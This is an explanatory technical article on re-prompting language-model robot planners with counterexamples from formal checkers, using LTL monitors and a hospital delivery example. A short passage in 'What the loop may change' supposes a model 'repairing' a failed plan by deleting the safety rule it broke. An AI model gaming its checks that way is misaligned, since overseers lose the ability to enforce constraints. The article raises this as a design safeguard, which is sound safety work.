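# Repairing Robot Plans with Counterexamples: Re-prompting a Language Model After a Formal Check Fails

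## What the repair loop does and the logic behind it

A robot that runs errands needs a plan, which is a finite sequence of high-level actions such as "go to the pharmacy" and "pick up the medicine". A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write such a plan from an instruction in ordinary English, even for a task that nobody anticipated. But the model produces likely text, and a likely plan can still take the robot somewhere it should not go. Engineers therefore pair the model with a checker, a program that decides whether a plan meets a specification (the goal and constraints, written as logical formulas). When a plan fails, they send the checker's evidence of the failure back to the model and ask for another plan.

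### From instruction to accepted plan or refusal

The loop begins when a person gives the language model an instruction. The model produces a plan, and the checker compares it with the specification before the robot moves. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If the plan violates a formula in the specification, the checker returns a counterexample, usually a record of the plan's course that shows which formula failed. Software then requests a new plan by sending the model a repair prompt that contains the failed plan and the counterexample, and the same checker tests the new plan.

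A round is one pass of proposing and checking a plan. Designers limit the number of rounds because the model may never produce an acceptable plan, and this limit is called the round budget. When the budget runs out, the system refuses the task. Refusal here includes both the decision not to do the task and what the robot then does and says.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, built a repair loop for household robots. Their checker labels each plan "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". If the plan is safe, the system releases it. If it is unsafe, the system sends the model a diagnostic report, for example that a metal pot in a running microwave will cause sparks, and the model revises the plan. If the verdict is unknown, the system asks the user and adds the answer to its information about the scene. The system rejects the task if the model declines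 to revise or the rounds run out. The checker uses an ontology, a formal catalogue of objects, properties and hazards. This suits rules such as "do not heat metal", but rules about order, such as "disinfect before entering", require temporal logic.

The model can also write something more general than a single plan. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write rule lists, which specify what an agent may do in any state of a world where moves sometimes slip. PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in such a world, checks each list. In one round, a rule list's worst-case probability of avoiding a moving obstacle was 0.187, below the required 0.7. The feedback identified a state where runs went wrong and the rule that had allowed the move. The model then added a condition to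 that rule, excluding every move that could slip into the obstacle's path. If neither the repair rounds nor a final search over small edits produces a rule list that passes, the system by default defers the run and records the failure.

The repair loop follows a pattern older than language-model planning. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique for writing programs automatically, alternates between a generator that proposes a program and a verifier that returns a case on which the program fails. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) uses a language model as the generator. The model writes heuristic functions, which guide a planner's search, and when one fails validation, the next prompt includes the failing state.

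Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting*, sent precondition errors back to the language model. A precondition is something that must be true before an action can run. For example, a robot must be holding groceries before it can put them in the fridge. These errors concern only whether the robot can act, and a plan it can carry out in full may still break a hospital's hygiene rules. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) addressed rules of this kind in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. Their system turns safety constraints into an automaton, tests each action the model proposes, and re-prompts the model with an explanation when an action would violate a constraint.

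### Traces and temporal formulas

Checking a plan against rules about order requires a record of what is true at each moment. The record consists of atomic propositions, which are basic statements, such as "the robot is in the ward", that are true or false at any given time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a labelling function that assigns to each state of the robot the set of propositions true in that state. All other propositions count as false. The plan's trace is the sequence of these sets over the course of the plan.

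Researchers differ on when to add an entry to a trace. Tumova and colleagues add one whenever a truth value changes, and they note that others sample at regular intervals. For plans made of discrete actions, it is convenient to record the starting state at position 0 and add an entry after each action, so that position 4 shows the world after the fourth action.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for rules over such sequences. In its original form the sequences never end, which fits a robot on permanent patrol. A delivery plan does end, and for plans of this kind researchers use a variant with finite traces. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give a compact definition. Take a trace with n positions, numbered 0 to n − 1, and let φ and ψ stand for any formulas. The operators then have these meanings at position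 i:

- G φ ("always"): φ holds at every position from i to the last.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some position from i to the last.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some position k, with k at or after i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including k.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): either φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at every position from i to the last.

The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) have their usual meanings at each position. A plan satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0 of the plan's trace.

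On an endless trace, G F kitchen means that the robot keeps coming back to the kitchen. On a finite trace, the same formula holds exactly when the robot is in the kitchen at the last position. This is because F kitchen holds at the last position only if the robot is in the kitchen then, and that final visit also makes F kitchen hold at every earlier position. Someone who copies this patrol rule from a textbook into a checker for finite plans will therefore check only where the robot ends up.

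Fionda and colleagues give another example, in which a delivery agent must charge at the next position whenever its battery is low. If the battery is low at the last position, the trace always violates the rule, because there is no next position.

If "Stay out of the ward until you sanitise" is written with U, the robot must sanitise at some point. If it is written with W, the robot can skip sanitising as long as it never enters the ward.

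### Safety rules and obligations

A checker can reject some plans partway through, but it can reject others only once the plan is known to have ended. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, make this distinction exact with four verdicts that a monitor can give after each position in a trace. A monitor is a program that reads a trace step by step and reports the status of a formula. Most monitors are automata built from the formula. Winkler and colleagues also present one that needs no automaton. After each position, it rewrites the formula into what remains to be checked, then tests whether any continuation could still satisfy or violate that remainder.

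| Verdict | If the trace ended here | If the trace goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent satisfaction | The formula holds | No continuation can break it |
| Current satisfaction | The formula holds | Some continuation breaks it |
| Current violation | The formula fails | Some continuation makes it hold |
| Permanent violation | The formula fails | No continuation can make it hold |

A safety rule, such as "never sanitise while carrying medicine", starts in current satisfaction. A single action that breaks the rule moves it to permanent violation, which nothing later in the plan can undo. An obligation, such as F delivered, starts in current violation because the robot has not delivered anything yet, and moves to permanent satisfaction when it does. If the robot never delivers, the verdict stays at current violation, and the obligation counts as failed only when the plan ends.

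Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, label such pending formulas "open". In their example, an agent must collect two keys. Once it has the first key, the formula for that key is true, but the formulas for the second key and the whole task remain open.

Many useful rules combine the two kinds. Fionda and colleagues' delivery agent must also eventually serve every request. Whenever a request arrives, this rule enters current violation until a delivery returns it to current satisfaction. No prefix can permanently violate the rule, so it counts as an obligation.

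While the robot still has actions to take, Yang and colleagues' system accepts a sequence if the automaton can still reach an accepting state. If the robot's last action is to stop, the automaton must already be in an accepting state.

A counterexample can locate a broken safety rule more precisely than a missed obligation. For a broken safety rule, it includes a flagged step, the action at which the checker first detects the violation. For a missed obligation, the checker can point only to the end of the plan, because until then the plan could still have met the obligation.

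The four verdicts come from the formula alone. Winkler and colleagues consider every possible sequence of truth values as a continuation, including sequences that no robot could follow in the actual building. A verdict of current violation therefore does not guarantee that the robot can still reach the goal from its current position.

### What an accepted plan guarantees

A checker is sound if it never accepts a plan that violates the specification in the given model of the world. When outcomes are uncertain, a checker that simulated only a few runs could miss a rare collision and accept a controller it should reject. Arya and colleagues avoid this by using PRISM to compute a lower and an upper bound on each worst-case probability, and they accept a rule list only if the less favourable bound meets the threshold. In their worked example, a stored rule list reaches 0.793, below the required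 0.8, so the system rejects it and generates another, which reaches 0.822.

A sound checker never accepts a bad plan, but it may reject a good one or fail to settle a case. Brindise and colleagues' tracker marks a formula true only if it holds on every continuation, and false only if it fails on every continuation. It may still return "open" for "φ and not φ", which no trace can satisfy, because it does not deduce the contradiction. This caution can add repair rounds.

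Every verdict is relative to the formulas and the model of the world, which people or other programs supply. Quartey (2026) writes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that a plan is correct relative to its specification, its grounding (the link between symbols and actual objects) and its action model.

Formulas are easy to get wrong. Quartey's example is F(kitchen ∧ F fridge), which seems to mean "go to the kitchen, then the fridge". It actually requires a fridge visit at the same time as the kitchen visit or later, and doesn't forbid an extra fridge visit beforehand. LTL expresses the order of events but does not measure elapsed time, so a checker with only LTL formulas will pass a plan that delivers the medicine three hours late.

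The risk grows when a language model writes the formula as well as the plan. *As You Wish* (2026) describes such a system for agricultural robots. One model writes the mission, another turns the user's description into an LTL formula, and SPIN, a model checker, checks the mission against the formula before the mission goes to the robot. Nothing guarantees that the formula matches what the user said, so an arbiter, either a person or a language model, first reviews and approves example runs. If SPIN then finds a violation, the system assumes the mission is wrong, an inference that depends on the arbiter having judged the runs correctly.

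The world model needs the same scrutiny. Yang and colleagues say that their system can detect any violation in advance if its truth values and its model of how actions change the world are perfect. In their simulated experiments, they read the truth values directly from the simulator. A robot in a real corridor has to rely on cameras and a map that may be a week old. If a porter has locked the hall and the map still shows it open, even a sound checker will accept a route through it, and the robot will stop at the door.

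### A hospital delivery robot

In this example, a robot must bring medicine to a hospital ward. It starts at its dock, carrying nothing. The building has five places, and the robot can travel in either direction along five connections: dock–pharmacy, pharmacy–hall, pharmacy–laundry, hall–ward and laundry–ward. It can therefore get from the pharmacy to the ward through either the hall or the laundry. The robot has four actions.

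| Action | When the robot can do it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The destination has a direct connection to the current place | The robot's location |
| Pick up | In the pharmacy | "Carrying" becomes true |
| Sanitise | In the laundry | "Sanitise" is true at the position this action produces, and false at the next unless the robot repeats the action |
| Hand over | In the ward, while carrying | "Carrying" becomes false; "delivered" becomes true and stays true |

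The robot has no action for putting the medicine down elsewhere. The atomic propositions are the five places, exactly one of which is true at any position, together with carrying, sanitise and delivered. The specification has three parts, and a plan must meet all of them:

- Goal: F delivered. The robot eventually hands over the medicine.
- Rule 1: G(laundry → (¬ward W sanitise)). Whenever the robot is in the laundry, it must from then on stay out of the ward until it has sanitised.
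- Rule 2: G ¬(carrying ∧ sanitise). The robot never sanitises while it is carrying the medicine, which the disinfectant could spoil.

Rule 1 applies however long the robot takes to get from the laundry to the ward, even if it detours back through the pharmacy and the hall.

Suppose the language model proposes plan A: go to the pharmacy, pick up, go to the laundry, go to the ward, hand over. Plan D is the same except that it goes through the hall.

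| Position | Plan A: action | Plan A: what is true | Plan D: action | Plan D: what is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | dock | (start) | dock |
| 1 | go to pharmacy | pharmacy | go to pharmacy | pharmacy |
| 2 | pick up | pharmacy, carrying | pick up | pharmacy, carrying |
| 3 | go to laundry | laundry, carrying | go to hall | hall, carrying |
| 4 | go to ward | ward, carrying | go to ward | ward, carrying |
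| 5 | hand over | ward, delivered | hand over | ward, delivered |

Plan A reaches the goal. F delivered is currently violated from position 0 to position 4 and permanently satisfied at position 5. Rule 2 also holds because the robot never sanitises. Each action's preconditions are met when the robot reaches that step, so a check for precondition errors alone, like that of Raman and colleagues, would find no fault.

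Rule 1 fails. At positions 0, 1 and 2 the robot is not in the laundry, so the "if … then" inside the rule is true. At position 3 the robot is in the laundry, so ¬ward W sanitise must hold from there on. The rule would still hold if the plan stopped there, because the robot is outside the ward. At position 4 the robot is in the ward and has not sanitised at position 3 or 4. The rule changes from currently satisfied to permanently violated, which the delivery at position 5 cannot undo, and the checker flags the fourth action, "go to ward".

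Plan D meets the whole specification. F delivered follows the same course as in plan A, and rule 2 holds again because the robot never sanitises. Rule 1 holds because the robot never enters the laundry, which makes the "if … then" true at all six positions. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (Brindise and Langbort, 2023) gives a rule the separate status "inactive" when its triggering condition does not occur. This status helps a reader of the result distinguish a robot that sanitised properly from one that never needed to.

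The choice of W over U in rule 1 would matter if plan D had one more action, "go to laundry", after the handover. The robot would then end its run in the laundry without sanitising. With W the plan would still pass, because the robot does not enter the ward again. With U it would fail, because U requires the robot to sanitise before the plan ends.

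## Setting up the check and reading what it returns

### What the loop may change

Before the first round, the designer has to ensure that the loop can change the plan but not the safety formulas. If the language model could edit both, it could "repair" plan A by deleting rule 1, and the robot would still enter the ward without sanitising. The table of actions needs the same protection, or the model could invent an action that puts the medicine down in the laundry.

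People can still correct a formula outside the loop. Yang and colleagues translate a designer's English constraints into LTL, and someone who knows LTL confirms each formula before the system enforces it. They cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one.

*VeriPlan* (2025), a planning tool for non-specialists, lets the user loosen a rule with a slider but does not let the language model do so. One scenario shows why even users should be slow to loosen rules. A counsellor must escort three family members, P2, P3 and P4, from a hospital waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. P3 must never be alone with P2 or with P4. After a few failed plans, the user halves the strictness of one rule, thinking that the counsellor might take P2 and P4 together. But the original rules already allowed a plan that the model had not found, the solution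 to the river-crossing puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The counsellor takes P3 first, then takes P2 and brings P3 back, then takes P4, and finally returns for P3.

Methods that repair the robot's abilities as well as its plan need a similar boundary. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) lets the repair process change assumptions about what the robot's skills achieve, but not the assumptions classed as hard.

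### Turning the plan into a model

A fixed list of actions becomes a chain of states. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a system that checks the plans of software agents, turns a plan with three tool calls into five states: a start, one state per call, and an end. Plan A becomes six states, one for each position from 0 to 5.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to write such a chain for the model checker NuSMV. Each fact, such as "carrying", becomes a true-or-false variable with a starting value. Another variable, the stage, counts through the actions. At each stage, the action changes the relevant facts, provided its preconditions hold. NuSMV evaluates LTL on endless traces, so the last state of a finite plan has to repeat forever.

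If an action can have several outcomes, a chain is no longer enough. Suppose someone sometimes locks the hall door. "Go to hall" then leads either to the hall or back to the pharmacy, and the model becomes a transition system with a branch at that point. A plan has to work on both branches. Tumova and colleagues treat this as a game in which an opponent picks the outcome. Plan D loses if the opponent picks the pharmacy, because its next action, "go to ward", is impossible from there. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies branching plans for software agents, rejects plans with this fault before they run. It requires every state of the plan to be reachable and every state before the end to have at least one possible next step.

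When the designer knows how likely each outcome is, the model can be a Markov decision process. The robot chooses an action in each state, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) models a warehouse robot that tries to move east from its charging station. It reaches the cell to the east with probability 0.9 and the cell to the south with probability 0.1. If the hall door is locked on one run in twenty, plan D delivers the medicine with probability 0.95. The specification then has to state the lowest acceptable probability.

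### Checking each action or the finished plan

The system can check each action as the model proposes it, or check the whole plan once it is finished. Checking each action catches a mistake before the model builds further steps on it, and can take little compute. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for simulated household tasks, tests every action's preconditions with about 250 lines of hand-written rules. This check doesn't call a language model, and its running time grows in proportion to the plan's length. If an action fails the check, the model can propose another from the same point, as in Yang and colleagues' system.

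However, an action can break no rule and still make the plan impossible to complete. Once the robot in plan A has picked up the medicine, a per-action check accepts "go to laundry". After that, the robot may not enter the ward until it sanitises, and it may not sanitise while carrying the medicine. It can get rid of the medicine only by handing it over in the ward, so it can no longer deliver anything. The checker will correctly reject "go to ward" and "sanitise", but it will still accept trips to the pharmacy, the hall and the dock.

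If the robot carries out each action as soon as the checker accepts it, the robot is now trapped with the medicine. If the robot has not moved yet, the model can still avoid this, but only if the system lets it withdraw an accepted action.

Checking the finished plan lets the model change any step, and the check can determine whether each obligation that was still open has been met. However, the model may write twenty useless steps after a mistake in the third. Little is wasted for a delivery robot whose plans have about five actions, so it makes sense to check the whole plan before the robot moves. A monitor should still run during the trip, because the building may differ from the map. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), a validator checks a plan before use, and a separate runtime monitor hands control to a fallback when the system nears a violation.

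### A monitor for rule 1

A monitor for rule 1 needs three states:

- Clear: the robot has no outstanding need to sanitise.
- Pending: the robot has been in the laundry and has not sanitised since.
- Broken: the robot entered the ward while the monitor was in Pending.

The monitor starts in Clear. At each position of the trace, it reads which propositions are true and moves accordingly.

| Current state | What the monitor reads | New state |
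|---|---|---|
| Clear | laundry without sanitise | Pending |
| Clear | anything else | Clear |
| Pending | sanitise | Clear |
| Pending | ward without sanitise | Broken |
| Pending | anything else | Pending |
| Broken | anything | Broken |

On plan A, the monitor stays in Clear at positions 0, 1 and 2, while the robot is at the dock and then in the pharmacy. At position 3 it reads "laundry, carrying" and moves to Pending. At position 4 it reads "ward, carrying" and moves to Broken. It stays in Broken when the robot hands over the medicine.

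The rule holds if the trace ends in Clear or Pending, so these are accepting states. Winkler and colleagues assign current satisfaction to an accepting state if the automaton can still reach a non-accepting one, as it can from both Clear and Pending. Broken is a permanent violation because the monitor cannot reach an accepting state from it. The monitor's state is more informative than its verdict, since Clear and Pending share a verdict but the robot is barred from the ward only in Pending.

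Long formulas can make automata very large, and in the worst case the time to build one grows doubly exponentially with formula length. Winkler and colleagues compared automata with their method of rewriting the formula after each position. Rewriting handled 18% more of their benchmark cases because automaton construction timed out on large formulas. Where both methods finished, automata were about twice as fast. Running the two in parallel handled about 30% more cases than automata alone.

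Designers can keep automata small by building one for each rule, but separate monitors miss conflicts between rules. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) gives the example of a booking system in which a customer who pays must eventually get a ticket and a customer who cancels must never get one. If a customer pays and then cancels, neither rule is permanently violated by itself, so neither monitor reports a permanent violation, but a monitor for both rules together reports one immediately.

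Even a joint monitor would miss the trap in the laundry, because the formulas allow the medicine to vanish from the robot's grip. To detect the trap, the checker also needs the model of what the robot can do.

### Searching the product

A model checker combines the plan's model with the monitor by exploring pairs of a model state and a monitor state. The set of all such pairs is called the product. Plan A has only one path, (0, Clear), (1, Clear), (2, Clear), (3, Pending), (4, Broken), and this path is the counterexample. In a model with branches, the search follows every branch and skips pairs it has already visited. If it runs out of pairs without reaching Broken, no run of the plan violates the rule.

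Ramani and colleagues describe bounded model checking, which reaches the same result by a different method. The checker writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some path of k steps starts in a valid initial state, follows the model's transitions and violates the rule. A general-purpose solver then looks for a solution. For plan A and rule 1, there is none at k = 3, and at k = 4 the solution is the violating trace. If the solver finds no solution, this proves only that no violation occurs within k steps, but for a plan with a fixed number of actions, setting k to that number checks the safety rules completely.

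To find a missed obligation on an endless trace, the checker searches for a lasso, a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever. It needs the whole lasso because no single state shows the violation. Tumova and colleagues use this search to find plans that satisfy a formula. A model checker runs the same search on the negated formula, so any lasso it finds violates the original.

The checker can also use the product to find the laundry trap. It builds the product from the monitors for both rules and the robot's full set of actions, instead of plan A's chain. It then searches backwards from the states where the robot has delivered the medicine, leaving out every state that breaks a rule. The search never reaches the state where the robot is in the laundry with the medicine, so no continuation from there can succeed. A per-action check that accepts only moves into states found by this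 search will never trap the robot, but it has to explore the whole building rather than a single plan.

### What the checker returns

Checkers return several kinds of evidence, depending on the model and on what went wrong.

| Evidence | When the checker returns it | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Violating prefix | An action breaks a safety rule | Positions 0 to 4 of plan A |
| Looping trace | The robot never meets an obligation | A plan that ends in the hall, so that the robot stays there forever with the medicine |
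| List of unsatisfied formulas | The checker tests each formula separately | For plan A, only rule 1 |
| Counterstrategy | The surroundings can defeat every plan | Someone locks the hall door whenever the robot is in the pharmacy |
| Failure probability with its worst states | The risk exceeds a set limit | Plan D fails on 5% of runs, always at the hall door |

In *CaMeLoT*, the model checker nuXmv prints that a named formula is false, followed by the states that lead to the violation. This trace shows where the plan went wrong, but it covers only one violation, and the plan may contain others. *VeriPlan* returns a list of all the broken rules it found, but the language model must work out where each one failed. Designers can send both, since the list is easy to produce once the monitors exist.

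A counterstrategy is a different kind of evidence because it concerns every possible plan. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines it as a strategy for the environment that forces a violation whatever the system does. For example, the locked door closes the hall route, and the laundry route fails because of rules 1 and 2. Asking the language model for another plan won't help, so something else has to change. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses the counterstrategy to derive candidate assumptions that would rule it out, such as that the door will eventually open, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

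The robot could also gain a new skill. In one example from *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a robot is carrying a full cup towards an area where empty cups are forbidden, and the cup unexpectedly becomes empty on the way. The language model proposes new skills, such as driving back so that the robot can put the cup down for refilling. A formal check then tests whether the robot is now guaranteed to complete its task. If it isn't, software analyses the counterstrategy and describes the problem to the model in ordinary language.

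In a probabilistic model, a single bad path may not be enough to show that a plan fails the check. If the limit on the probability of entering a human zone is 0.3, a path with probability 0.1 does not break it by itself. Feng and colleagues therefore return a critical subsystem, a part of the model in which the probability of reaching the bad state already exceeds the limit. In their warehouse example, it has six states. They also describe the subsystem in sentences, such as "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area", and search for the smallest set that covers every state. Four sentences are enough, because one of them describes the robot's behaviour in three states. These sentences are less precise than a list of the states, since the robot may not move south in every state north of the pick-up area.

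### Three verdicts instead of two

Besides the evidence, the checker returns an overall verdict. *LexiCon* (2025), a planning benchmark, calls a plan invalid if an action's preconditions fail, if the plan breaks a constraint, or if it ends short of the goal. This is adequate for scoring, but these failures call for different repairs. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, use three verdicts:

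- Unsafe: an action is impossible or breaks a safety constraint.
- Safe but not goal: the robot can carry out the plan safely, but the plan does not reach the goal.
- Valid: the plan is safe and reaches the goal.

For an unsafe plan, their system sends the model the failing action, its position and the requirement it violated. If the plan is merely incomplete, the model continues without correction, and a valid plan ends the search. (They apply the verdicts to draft plans while the model is still reasoning, but the same distinction works between rounds.)

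Suppose the model proposes only the first three actions of plan D: go to the pharmacy, pick up, go to the hall. All three are correct, but the plan needs two more. If the check returned only "invalid", the model might abandon the hall and try the laundry. Xu and colleagues did not compare their system with a two-verdict version, so the case for three verdicts rests on this reasoning, not on a measured gain.

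The checker may need a fourth verdict, for plans that are safe so far but can no longer reach the goal. The first three actions of plan A are also safe and stop short of the goal, but they leave the robot in the trap, so advice to continue would be wrong. A checker that has done the backward search described above can report this verdict.

### Movement that the plan does not list

A checker can wrongly pass a plan even when it applies the correct rule to the correct plan, because one high-level action may involve several movements that the trace doesn't record. In the delivery example, "go" works only between connected places, so every place the robot visits appears in the trace. Many real robots accept a command such as "go to ward" from anywhere and let navigation software choose the route. From the pharmacy, the route through the hall is as short as the one through the laundry. If the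 software picks the laundry, the trace still shows only "pharmacy" followed by "ward", so the monitor for rule 1 stays in Clear and the plan passes.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *GARV*. Their method requires an action contract, which describes every movement and side effect that an action may produce on a given map. The method uses the contract to expand the plan, then searches combinations of the robot's location, the monitor's state and the current step of the plan. If any permitted route breaks the rule, it returns that route as a counterexample. It can also look for a safe route when the robot's software can enforce one.

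In a controlled test with 28 cases, 12 contained a hazard that the high-level plan did not show. The monitor accepted all 12 plans as written and rejected all 12 after expansion. It also gave the expected verdict on the other 16 cases, 14 safe and two openly unsafe. Das and colleagues designed the 12 cases to hide a hazard, so the result confirms that expansion exposes such hazards but does not show how common they are.

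They also ran 14 cases with two existing systems. SPINE, a language-model planner, wrote the plans, and RoboGuard derived the safety rules and checked the plans against them. RoboGuard produced the correct rule for all four maps, which was to stay out of a construction area, but it still accepted two plans whose routes ran through that area. It blocked two plans that explicitly named the area and correctly accepted five safe ones.

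The checker returned no verdict in the remaining five cases because it could not read the format SPINE had used for its "inspect" commands. A loop that treated a lack of objections as approval would have released all five plans unchecked. The sample is small, with one trial per case and no physical robot, but it shows that both faults can arise between systems that other researchers built.

Expanding the plan added little time to the check itself. In the controlled test, the average trace grew from 1.21 to 2.86 actions, and the average monitor call rose from 0.54 to 0.69 milliseconds, not counting the time for the expansion.

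Checking only the route that the software is expected to take may not be enough. In one of Das and colleagues' cases, the selected route was safe but another of the same length was not. The delivery robot has the same problem at the pharmacy. Either the check must cover both routes, or the plan must specify the hall and the navigation software must follow it. The check's result also depends on the map and the contract, so a missing corridor or an undocumented side effect can invalidate it.

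### Language models as judges and translators

A sound checker keeps the robot from carrying out invalid plans, however often the language model writes them. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, for example, a symbolic validator checks GPT-4's plans for a block-stacking robot and approves only those that follow the rules and reach the goal. This protection is lost if another language model does the checking.

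*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to check the plan. The model examines each action together with its neighbours and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or to add a missing step before it. The system also translates the task into LTL, but it only gives the formula's propositions to the model as guidance, and no program tests the plan against the formula. The best F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65. Removing the LTL raised the average number of ordering errors per plan only from 9.47 to 9.80, whereas removing the language model's check raised it to 16.48.

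One reason may be that the formulas can be weak. For "Heat water, add tea, serve", the example translation requires only that each action happen eventually, so a plan that serves the tea first would satisfy it. The judge's limited window is another problem for rules like rule 1. With the best setting, it covers up to five actions on either side of the current one. If the robot visits the laundry and then takes ten other actions before entering the ward, the two events will not appear in the same window. The monitor, by contrast, stays in Pending for as long as necessary.

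Ramani and colleagues gave language models the narrower job of translating plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, into NuSMV models and LTL goals. NuSMV then decided whether each plan was valid. They also asked the same language models to judge the plans directly.

| Language model | Method | No verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Translation, then NuSMV | 6.87% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30% |
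| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o | Translation, then NuSMV | 34.61% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepted. The scores exclude cases with no verdict, so GPT-5's 96.3% applies only to the plans that NuSMV could process.

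For both language models, direct judgement scored higher than translation followed by a formal check. NuSMV correctly checks the formal model it receives, but not whether that model matches the plan. Ramani and colleagues found several cases in which GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do. With translation, precision was 99.44%, so about one accepted plan in 180 was invalid. Direct judgement lowers this to about one in 290, but it is still not sound.

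The delivery robot can avoid this translation step. It has four actions with fixed preconditions and effects, so a short conventional program can turn any list of them into a chain of states the same way every time. The program should reject any action it does not recognise. *LexiCon*'s verifier instead replaces a malformed action with the legal action closest in spelling. On a robot, this would be safe only if the robot then carried out the corrected list rather than the model's original.

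## Writing the repair prompt

For plan A, a model checker returns the formula for rule 1, marked false, and the variable values at positions 0 to 4. Software must turn this output into a message that helps a language model write a better plan. In *CaMeLoT*, the message contains the violated property, a simplified description of the path to the violation, and general repair instructions.

A conventional program can do this conversion. It replaces the formula with an English sentence that someone approved along with it, matches position 4 to the plan's fourth action, and replaces each variable with a phrase such as "in the ward". *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) uses a similar method for a two-armed robot. When a movement fails, software fills a sentence template with the action, the arm, and either the collision or the object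 that was out of reach. The software also returns a short comment and an execution trace that shows the failed step. The language model can then add a constraint to the planning problem, for example that one arm cannot reach the knife.

### What the message can contain

| Content | For plan A | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Unsafe | The model should change the plan, not just extend it |
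| Violated rule in words | After visiting the laundry, stay out of the ward until you have sanitised | The original prompt may not have contained the rule |
| Flagged step | Step 4, "go to ward" | The new plan must differ from the old one at this step or earlier |
| Truth values before and after the step | Before: laundry, carrying. After: ward, carrying | They show which change broke the rule |
| Full trace | Positions 0 to 4 | An earlier event, here the laundry visit, may have made the step unacceptable |
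| Actions allowed at that point | "Go to pharmacy" | The model can avoid impossible and forbidden actions |
| Earlier failed plans | None in the first round | The model can avoid repeating them |
| Rules the plan already meets | The goal and rule 2 | The model can avoid breaking them during the repair |

A rule's number is no substitute for its wording. Wu and colleagues give "Plan rejected: Rule 4 violation" as an example of feedback that a model can do little with. Their own reports trace the violation from the action, through the safety rule, to the hazard. (With bare rejections, their system gave up on more tasks that it could have completed safely.)

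A repair prompt can work much better when it includes a concrete failing case along with the violated rule. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered questions about what a device must do, and adding such a case to the violated requirements raised final accuracy from 80.0% to 98.5%.

Repair prompts differ in how much history they include. The prompt in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* includes every earlier program and its feedback. It also gives the failing state, the states that could follow it, and the score the model's program assigned to each. *T3 Planner* (2025), a system for planning robot motion, sends the previous failed result and asks the model to reflect on what went wrong.

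The checker has to test each rule separately to list the ones a plan already meets. *LAD-VF* (2025), a method for improving a robot planner's prompts, tests rules this way and then calculates the share that the plan breaks. A plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules scores 0.2. That score is enough for comparing prompts, but a repair prompt should name the rules, because the model has to fix the three violations while still meeting the other twelve rules.

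### Three messages for plan A

Suppose that the original prompt contained the task, the map and the four actions, but not the two rules. The shortest repair prompt is a bare rejection:

> The checker rejected your plan. Write a new plan.

The model has to guess whether an action was impossible, the plan missed its goal, or the robot broke a rule. An arbitrary change to the plan might still succeed in this building, because the hall is the only other route to the ward, but it probably wouldn't in a building with forty rooms.

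A more useful message gives the flagged step and the rule:

> The checker rejected your plan at step 4, "go to ward". This step breaks the rule that, after visiting the laundry, the robot must stay out of the ward until it has sanitised. Write a new plan.

The obvious repair, adding "sanitise" before step 4, breaks rule 2 because the robot is carrying the medicine. The model has not seen rule 2, so unless it infers that a second rule exists, the check will reveal the problem only in the next round.

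The longest message gives the full counterexample and the allowed alternatives:

> The checker rejected your plan because it is unsafe. This is what happens when the robot follows it:
>
> - Start: the robot is at the dock.
> - Step 1, go to pharmacy: it is in the pharmacy.
> - Step 2, pick up: it is in the pharmacy, carrying the medicine.
> - Step 3, go to laundry: it is in the laundry, carrying the medicine.
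> - Step 4, go to ward: it is in the ward, carrying the medicine.
>
> Step 4 breaks the rule that after visiting the laundry, the robot must stay out of the ward until it has sanitised.
>
> Your plan meets these requirements: the robot delivers the medicine, and it never sanitises while carrying the medicine.
>
> After step 3, the only action that breaks no rule is "go to pharmacy".
>
> Write a complete new plan. You may change any step.

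The model now has both rules, but it still has to combine them to infer that the robot must not enter the laundry with the medicine. The list of allowed actions could even mislead it. If the robot goes back to the pharmacy and then through the hall, it breaks rule 1 when it enters the ward, because it still has not sanitised.

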